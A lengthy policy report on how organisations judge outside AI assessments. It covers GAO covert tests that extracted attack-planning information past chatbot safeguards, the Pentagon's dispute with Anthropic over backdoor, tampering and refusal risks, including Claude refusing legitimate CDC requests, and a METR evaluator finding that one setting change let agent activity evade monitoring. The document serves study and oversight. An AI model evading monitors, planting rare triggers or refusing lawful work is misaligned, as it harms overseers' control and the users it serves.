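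The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* on the day the Harvard study appeared. For the report, GAO staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and obtained feasible information for planning attacks from all four, despite their safeguards. GAO accepts that the information was not new, and that the time needed to get such results could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

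### A warning that few could check

Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised the opposite problem, because many organisations had to decide how to respond to a warning before they could test the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government, describes what happened next in Washington.

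Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the court, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules under which agencies could use the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. The court's account of the briefings and discussions comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not dispute it.

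An agency with access could check Anthropic's claim itself by running the model on software it already knew well and counting how many real faults the model found. The fictional bank had no access, so it had to judge the claim without testing the model.

Suppose the bank's head of technology had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could carry out a long attack on a company network by itself. A developer with such a model would probably announce it, but one that wanted publicity might make the same claim about a weaker model. If a developer with such a model was twice as likely to make the announcement as one without it, the announcement should have raised the estimate to 46%.

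AISI then reported that the model had completed its simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose that, allowing for faults in the test, this result was 16 times as likely with the ability as without it. The estimate should have risen from 46% to 93%. The bank could discount Anthropic's announcement heavily and still take the threat seriously, because most of the increase came from AISI, which had nothing to sell.

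A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the bank was in much danger. AISI's network had no defenders. The improvement was also less sudden than it sounded, since an older model had, on average, already got about halfway through the same attack. And Anthropic stood to gain customers and influence if people believed its model was uniquely powerful.

Later evidence counted most against the last point. By December a competitor's model had taken over AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, so Anthropic's marketing department had not invented the danger, and it was not confined to Anthropic's products. The doubt about defenders partly remains, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff.

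A bank that read the April reports and brought forward some cheap repairs therefore acted sensibly, and this would have been true even if the model had turned out weaker than claimed. Closing its online service for a month would have been far too drastic, because nobody had measured the size of the threat on a defended network. If the bank had waited for proof from a network like its own before acting, it might still not have made the repairs.

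### The Pentagon's case against a supplier

While some agencies were preparing to use Mythos, the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) was treating its developer, Anthropic, as a national security risk. The dispute was about an earlier product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

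In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not foreseen what AI would make possible in surveillance. Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. Events then moved quickly:

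| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the department will designate the company a supply-chain risk |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael completes a four-page risk memorandum |
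| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two different laws |
| 26 March | A district court in California suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | The district court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full appeals court |

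The district court considered only one analysis behind the designation, Michael's memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the department would have to operate a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are concealed ways to get in or take control.

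According to Michael, these risks were potentially manageable until the contract negotiations, but became unacceptable because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded a role in approving operational decisions, grew more hostile in the press and questioned how the military was using its technology during active operations.

Everything Michael described as getting worse was evidence about Anthropic's intent rather than its capability. A supplier's anger does not show whether it can reach a model already running on a customer's computers. To judge that, the department needed to know how the software worked, and the memorandum did not explain how Anthropic could do what Michael feared.

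The memorandum also came too late to inform Hegseth's announcement of the result, because Michael wrote his analysis one business day afterwards. A supplier of background checks had produced a report on Anthropic on 26 February, two days after Hegseth threatened the designation. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence in that report of the risks Michael described.

### What the government feared

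The government's argument does not depend on the memorandum's weakest claims. A commander needs to know that software will do what it should, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, whatever the reason for it. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, told the California court that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in the appeals case, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

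The government could point to three incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive alarmed the department by questioning the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Michael also reported that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, any official responsible for missile defence would have had reason to object.

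Each incident looks less serious once the details are known. The CDC was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. The telephone call would have been required by contract. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use on the department's systems and could not see the requests the department sent to the model.

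These answers leave part of the government's concern unresolved. Developers train models to refuse some tasks, and that training still affects the models after delivery. The CDC incident showed that such refusals could obstruct legitimate government work. The important question was how often Claude Gov would refuse, which the department could have measured.

### What the department's own tests could have shown

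The department and the cloud companies that host Claude already ran security tests and their own evaluations before each new model went into use. They gave the model requests that imitated real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic did not supervise these tests. The district court noted that the official record of the decision did not discuss the department's ability to test each model in advance or explain why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

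The record also lacked basic facts about the product that an engineer could have explained quickly. Once the department has installed a Claude model, the model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department decides whether to install it.

The government's position shifted once the case reached court. In a declaration dated 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he no longer made this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

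The technical account came from two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, and Judge Lin accepted it because the government offered nothing to contradict it. The government itself relied on part of the account to describe the department's testing. The account is good evidence that Anthropic had no remote access, because the department could easily have shown otherwise, but it is much weaker evidence that the department's tests would catch deliberate tampering.

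A supplier that wanted to hide a harmful function in a model would give it a rare trigger. If only one request in 100,000 set it off, a test with 3,000 random requests would have about a 3% chance of revealing it. The fear of a poisoned update is therefore reasonable in principle, even when a model has passed its tests. But it applies to every supplier of such models. To single out Anthropic, the department needed evidence that it was more likely than the others to tamper.

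The department's evidence pointed weakly, if at all, to sabotage. Anthropic stated its objections openly, refused to sign and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company planning secret sabotage would have had more reason to accept the contract and say nothing. Anthropic had also obtained Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the disputed restrictions already in place. This does not prove that the company would never interfere, but a public dispute is weak evidence that it would.

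The department could have divided the problem into two estimates, as the bank did with the chance of an attack. If there was a 2% chance that a supplier would tamper with its next model, and the department's tests would catch half of all such changes, a 1% risk of undetected tampering would remain. To estimate what share its tests would catch, the department could have asked one team to plant hidden functions in a copy of an open model and another team to look for them. It could have used the result to judge every AI supplier, including those that replaced Anthropic.

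Refusals would have been easier to test. The department could have taken 300 lawful tasks from recent work, including urgent ones, and given them to Claude Gov and to rival models. If Claude Gov refused none of them, its refusal rate on such tasks would probably be below 1%. Twenty refusals would have been a much better reason to replace it than the tone of Amodei's interviews.

Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons also deserved a test. It was an outside assessment from the people who knew the model best, and Anthropic risked losing the department's business over it. That made it more credible than a supplier's usual claims, though Anthropic also objected on principle, which might have biased its reading of the evidence. The court's account of the dispute includes no attempt by the department to check the warning.

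Finally, the assessment came from the wrong office. The department's regulations require an assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence before a designation of this kind. Michael was Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic while he wrote about the risk the company posed. He said that after reorganisations in 2025, his office had taken over AI supply-chain assessments because it had the expertise. Judge Lin replied that nobody had changed the regulation, and that Michael had not claimed the intelligence office was unavailable.

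The missing assessment mattered. Michael's office may well have understood AI better than intelligence officers did, but the dispute had come to depend on intent, which intelligence officers are supposed to investigate. They also would have had no contract to negotiate.

### Two courts and two laws

Judge Lin ruled on a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the law targets covert acts, so a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not qualify. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures, although the law requires it. One such measure was to stop buying from Anthropic, which she agreed the department was free to do.

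Judge Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Hegseth had announced that companies working with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled against it on some claims about particular agencies.

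Judge Lin thought that the discussions about Mythos and two other government actions were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened, as an alternative to the designation, to use a law that would have treated Anthropic's products as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

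Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had challenged that decision separately in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. This second designation remained in place, and on 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported.

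The appeals judges refused to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains vital AI technology during a military conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* also quotes the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

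On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a risk covered by the statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he relied on restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. He also cited the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in the overseas operation. He reasoned that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its terms through training, the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

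The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Its reasoning did not need the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had abandoned that claim. The majority also rejected Anthropic's argument that the 2018 law requires a finding of malice.

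Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant the law for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

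The two courts could reach opposite results on the designations because they applied different laws. They disagreed more directly about the Constitution. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals court held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Lin also thought Anthropic should have had advance notice, whereas the appeals court was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards.

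After the September ruling, the department could continue to exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work. The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### What the rulings leave open about the technology

The judges had to decide whether Hegseth had the legal power to act and had given adequate reasons. Neither court tested Claude. Courts usually defer to officials on national security, and they can uphold a decision as reasonable without finding that it was correct. The rulings are therefore poor evidence of how Claude would perform, whether the claim is that it would fail in an operation (September) or that it would always work (August).

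The technical claims are easier to judge one at a time:

| Feared problem | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alters or shuts off a model in use | The government abandoned this claim |
| A model in use gets worse as new data arrives | An installed model does not change by itself, and the government did not dispute this |
| A future version contains a hidden change | Possible with any supplier; the department decides whether to install it, but its tests might miss a rare trigger |
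| The model refuses a lawful task | The commercial version did this at the CDC; a test on military tasks would show how often Claude Gov does |

The reported use of Mythos by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, adds little to this table. It suggests that at least some officials did not regard all of Anthropic's software as too dangerous to use. But an agency can use a model to look for software faults on an isolated computer, where a refusal delays the work by a few minutes, and have good reason not to rely on it in a weapon. A bank might similarly let an AI agent draft emails but forbid it to release payments.

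### The errors, and what would have exposed them sooner

The Pentagon wrongly inferred what Anthropic could do from how Anthropic behaved. The department could have corrected this error before 27 February by asking its own testers whether Anthropic could access a model after it was installed. It could then have counted refusals to check whether there was any basis for the more reasonable fear, that the model would refuse tasks. If there had been many refusals, the department could have changed supplier under ordinary purchasing rules, with much better evidence and probably with Anthropic's help.

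The Harvard study illustrates the mistake of treating a published finding as a solved problem. If evaluators repeated each serious test on the developer's next model and published both results, customers would know within months which faults remained. GAO exposed a similar mistake, that of assuming safeguards work because they exist. Developers and customers could have discovered the mistake sooner if outsiders had tried persistently to get round the safeguards before release and reported how much effort it took.

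The response to Mythos Preview is harder to call a failure, because the warning was largely right. Banks that misjudged it probably either treated a result from an undefended network as a forecast for a defended one, or dismissed the result because the network had no defenders. A trial in which the model attacked a copy of a real bank's network, defended by the bank's own security staff, would have provided evidence against either mistake. It would have required cooperation between Anthropic and AISI, which had the model, and banks, which had the networks and staff.

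## Why organisations defer or dismiss, and what corrects it

Knowing how to weigh a report is of little use if nobody has time to do it, or if the person who does it will suffer for disagreeing.

### Too few people to check

An organisation that loses its testers can only take an outside report on trust or ignore it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the authorised civilian posts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, as Military Times (2026) reported from a GAO audit. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September. The cut in staff was smaller than the cut in posts, because only 82 civilians worked there before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

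The office also oversaw fewer weapons programmes. Its list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some programmes left the list for harmless reasons, such as completed testing, cancellation or a merger. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Those decisions are harder to interpret, because an office with fewer staff is under pressure to decide that more programmes don't need oversight.

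There were about 3.2 programmes per civilian staff member before the cuts and 3.8 after. These figures exclude contractors and ignore differences in staff expertise, so the seemingly modest increase may understate the effect of the cuts. Officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

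Hegseth justified the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), writing that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. It concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not confirm any case in which this had happened.

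For that finding, GAO relied partly on interviews with staff who had lost colleagues and might well exaggerate the damage. But a year without a confirmed failure is weak reassurance, because weapons take years to reach troops and Hegseth cut the office that would find their faults.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI office, which promotes safe and lawful use of AI across the department, was also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. A council meant to help departments solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that time four departments had difficulties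 that it might have eased.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. GAO chose the ten from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the results may not be representative of the whole department. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, which may well mean their teams were checking properly.

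The obvious remedy is to hire testers. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the staffing needs of the responsible-AI office. A small organisation can at least protect the little capacity it has. The bank could assign one employee to rerun its stored payment tests and fund that work from a budget the head of payments does not control. It should also keep its own copy of the test data. DOT&E depended on a contractor's system for its data, and GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own system.

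### Deadlines that leave no time to test

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that prioritises adopting AI quickly. Accounts of its best-known clause differ. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department must deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes an order to set up a schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment within 30 days. On the second reading, an official could have a model ready in 30 days and still decide not to use it, but an official judged on speed may deploy it anyway.

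The department argues that delay is also dangerous. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that it had never used AI to its full potential, and GAO accepts that rivals are investing heavily. Hegseth said of weapons buying in general, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Some soldiers may die for lack of a useful tool that is still in testing, and those deaths will not appear in any test report. Slow testing can also greatly reduce the time a customer has the latest model. If suppliers release a better model every four months and the customer tests each one for two, it has the newest model only half the time.

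Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the department removed should have gone long ago. But they argue that a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will avoid a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. The department's own 2022 plan made a similar argument, that trust in AI would speed its adoption. Neither document measures this effect. Kane and Chaudhry also note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for reliable and controllable AI but did not name an office to ensure it or fund the work.

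Whether 30 days is enough depends on what could go wrong. If a team scores ten realistic tasks a day and sees no failures for 30 days, it can estimate by the rule of three that the failure rate is below about 1%. That may be fine for summarising documents. For a weapon that needs a limit of 0.1%, the same team would need about 300 days without a failure.

A single deadline for every use is therefore a poor rule. The department could let staff draft emails with a new model in the first week and keep the old one for targeting until the testers have finished. It could also prepare tasks, scoring rules and secure computers before the release, so that testing starts on the first day. The bank can do the same when its supplier announces an update.

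### Blame, and rules that name an assessor

A manager who turns out to be wrong can blame an approved assessor if she followed it, but takes the blame herself if she overruled it. Suppose the assessor approves an agent that failed the bank's own trial, so the chance that it is unsafe is 21%, as in the earlier example. The bank should decline the agent. Its head of payments would lose 2 points of reputation by declining, because she would have to explain the lost savings. If the agent failed after deployment, she would lose 20 points if she had chosen it on her own judgement, but only 5 if she could cite the assessor.

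She loses 4.2 points on average if she deploys without the assessor's approval, so she declines, but she goes ahead when she has it because she then loses only about 1 point. She may understand the evidence perfectly and still make the wrong decision for the bank. The same incentive encourages needless refusals after a well-publicised warning, because citing the warning protects a manager from criticism and the lost savings are hard to see.

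Rules can make this incentive much stronger. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to let brokerages hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies had rated highly. American bank regulators adopted similar rules in 2001. A bank then typically needed $8 of capital for every $100 of business loans and $4 for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the two highest ratings. Under these rules, a bank that doubted a rating got no benefit from investigating it. The companies that issued the securities usually paid for the ratings.

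Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. The rules contributed by giving a large group of buyers the same reason not to analyse the securities themselves. The agencies' models were also wrong, and many investors who were free to do their own analysis relied on ratings anyway.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and write their own standards of creditworthiness. The SEC did not finish removing them from its rule for money-market funds until 2015, and the Act did not cover private investment contracts or foreign rules. Banks may still consult ratings, but regulators expect them to do their own analysis as well.

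Replacing an assessor does not always make a rule stricter. In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings for home-mortgage securities and paid an investment firm to estimate losses instead. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that insurers' capital requirements for these securities fell sharply.

Lawmakers could repeat the mistake with AI if they let buyers rely on a designated verifier's certificate instead of giving their own reasons. A better rule would require the bank to explain why the assessor's tests apply to its payments. The bank's directors can reduce the incentive to defer by reviewing both good and bad outcomes and judging each decision on what the manager knew at the time. They would then sometimes have to defend a manager who had good reasons to overrule an assessor but turned out to be wrong.

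### Copying other organisations

Organisations also defer to one another. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same mistake. This can happen in an *informational cascade*, which begins when people ignore their own evidence because of what others decided before them.

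Suppose several banks decide, one after another, whether to buy the same agent. Half of such agents are safe, and buying an unsafe one is as bad as rejecting a safe one. Each bank runs its own trial, which is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier banks decided but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a bank follows its own trial.

The agent passes the first two trials, and both banks buy it. At the third bank, it fails. The managers there can work out that the first two trials were passes, and two passes outweigh one failure. The chance that the agent is safe is still 70%, so they buy it. The fourth bank learns nothing from that purchase, because the third would have bought the agent whatever its trial found. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and buys it too, as does every bank after it. The fiftieth bank sees that 49 others have bought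 the agent, but only the first two trials influenced those decisions.

If the agent is unsafe, the first two trials have a 9% chance of both wrongly passing it. If the first two disagree, the next two can start a cascade in the same way, so the total chance of a wrong cascade is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 21 banks instead shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

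Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that cascades are fragile because they depend on so little evidence. If the third bank had run a trial that was right 90% of the time, and the agent had failed it, the chance that the agent was safe would have dropped to 38% and the bank would have declined. Its refusal would also have alerted the others. Banks can therefore protect themselves by asking earlier buyers what they measured, and by writing down their own estimate before they learn who else has bought the agent.

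In the laboratory, people are less prone to cascades than the theory implies. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined 13 experiments based on this model. When participants would have done better to follow the others and ignore their own information, they earned only 53% of what they could have, barely more than by choosing at random. They trusted their own information too much, much like the people who underweight advice. Unlike managers, though, these participants had no boss to judge them. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) argued that managers may copy one another to protect their reputations, because a mistake that everybody made looks less like incompetence. The bank's managers could therefore give outside evidence too little weight and still be too quick to buy what their competitors have bought.

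### One office that sets and applies the standard

An assessor's errors are more likely to go uncorrected if nobody else can see its methods. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It orders the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

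The Director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because, on its interpretation of the order, one person both sets the standard and judges models against it, and no qualified outsider can catch errors. The text of the order gives one person somewhat less control than that, since three agencies develop the process together. But all three belong to the same government, and none has to explain its decisions to anyone outside it.

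The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a published test can help developers train their models for it and can show an enemy which attacks the government considers possible. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the main benefit may be early warning of new hacking tools, which a government would want to keep private anyway. On this view, the framework was never meant to certify a model as safe, so comparing it with secret tests of cars or medicines is misleading.

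These arguments justify hiding the test tasks better than they justify hiding everything else. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a government can reasonably review models before release. She points out that the thresholds in export rules for encryption and computing hardware have been public for decades, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how officials would test their products.

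The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, though the extra step would take time and money. They do not depend on AI developers for funding, but many depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to criticise an NSA standard.

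If the fictional bank were American, it could make little use of the results, because the order provides for sharing assessments only with developers and researchers. It mentions community banks only among the organisations that might receive security tools. The programme also has gaps. The White House excluded models that anyone can download, as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports, and these may be the ones that ordinary criminals use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer could decline to take part. The bank should therefore not take a model's absence from a government list as a sign that it is harmless.

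### Why people dismiss outsiders

Research on engineers suggests one reason organisations dismiss good warnings from outside. In *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1982), Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied 50 project groups at a research and development facility. They defined the syndrome as a stable group's tendency to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge of its field, which leads it to reject outsiders' ideas. Performance rose with members' average time together up to about a year and a half, then levelled off, and had fallen noticeably by five years. Members of long-standing groups also talked less to colleagues and outside experts.

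The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Katz and Allen measured how much people communicated, not how often they rejected a good idea, and did not assign engineers to groups at random. A group may have stayed together because its project was old and had run out of interesting problems. Still, the finding fits the history of the Mark 14 torpedo, whose designers spent months blaming the crews for its failures.

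People also tend to overvalue things they have made. In *The IKEA Effect*, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) asked people to fold origami and bid for it. They bid about 23 cents for their own work, while others bid about 5 cents for it. Testing an AI agent is very different from folding paper, but the bank's staff may overvalue their trial in the same way after working on it for two months. If an outside report then contradicts the result, the people who designed the trial are poorly placed to decide which is right.

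The bank can ask someone from another department to compare the outside assessment with its own trial result, and can put an outsider on the trial team from the start. Before the trial begins, the team should write down what outside findings would make it doubt its own result. These remedies take little effort and could plausibly work, but Katz and Allen's study did not test them.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

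Of the remedies that apply to several of these causes, dissent has the most direct experimental evidence. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared groups that had an apparently sincere dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas, even when people knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. Listeners can dismiss assigned objections as part of the role, whereas someone who sincerely disagrees takes a risk and may be right.

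Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups of employees and managers searched for information in a more balanced way when their members really disagreed. Having a devil's advocate helped less, but it is still better than having none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

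These studies lasted hours and used invented problems, so they cannot show how dissent works after two people have argued about the same project for a year. They suggest that before appointing a critic, the bank should look for somebody who already doubts the agent, perhaps a clerk who has worked with it. If everybody agrees, appointing a critic is worth the small effort.

Less evidence supports recording the dissent. The American estimate on Iraq printed its dissents, but readers mainly noticed the majority view. A written objection is more likely to be useful if it appears beside the main conclusion and names a fact that would settle the matter, such as the dimensions of the Italian rocket. Recording the objection also lets the directors find out later who was right.

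### Scoring past forecasts

To score an assessor, the bank needs forecasts with probabilities and outcomes it can check. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to each of ten claims and seven come true. Its score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.25. Answering 50% every time would have earned the same score, and answering 70% would have earned 0.21.

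If an assessor believes that an event has probability q but states p, the formula gives it an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p = q. Exaggerating a danger or playing it down therefore makes the assessor's expected score worse. Statisticians call a formula with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

Scoring has a good record outside AI. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) scored forecasts of world events by thousands of people in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The researchers put the best forecasters from one year in teams together the next year, and they continued to do well, so past scores were useful for choosing forecasters. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy. The questions had clear answers within months, unlike many warnings about AI.

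Comparing assessors by their scores also takes many questions. Suppose one assessor's long-run score is 0.15 and another's is 0.20, and the difference between their scores on a single question typically varies by about 0.2. Both would have to answer the same 60 or so questions before the gap stood out from chance. As far as the bank could tell from their reports, no AI assessor has published nearly that many checkable probabilities. The bank can start by asking its suppliers and consultants for a few each year.

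Nobody can check an assessor's accuracy without access to its reports. In August 2026, Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had removed all of its public reports from its website. The law still requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of a classified report, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). But foreign buyers and historians have lost the easiest way to compare the office's predictions with later events.

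### Duties to answer findings

Developers publicly answered only 14% of the significant findings in the Belfer Center study. A duty to respond would make it harder for them to ignore an outside report without giving a reason, while still allowing them to reject a bad one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports, and make a named senior employee responsible for the response. No AI developer has yet worked under such a duty for long enough to show whether it helps.

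An older example comes from the US government, where agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO reports that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. Nobody knows how much the reporting duty contributes to that rate, because GAO can also embarrass agencies in front of the committees that set their budgets.

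Requiring an organisation to answer a finding does not guarantee that it will act. In October 2026, GAO had to ask Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two earlier recommendations on AI. If there is no penalty for silence, the organisation may not even answer. Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report how its reorganisation had affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. The bank can impose a penalty more simply, through a contract that requires the supplier to answer each serious finding within, say, 30 days and lets the bank switch the agent off without paying if the supplier does not.

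### Assessors who work inside the developer

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They can examine things that external tests cannot, such as how the developer monitors its own AI agents. Two trials took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. For example, changing one software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR considered this weakness very hard to notice without knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

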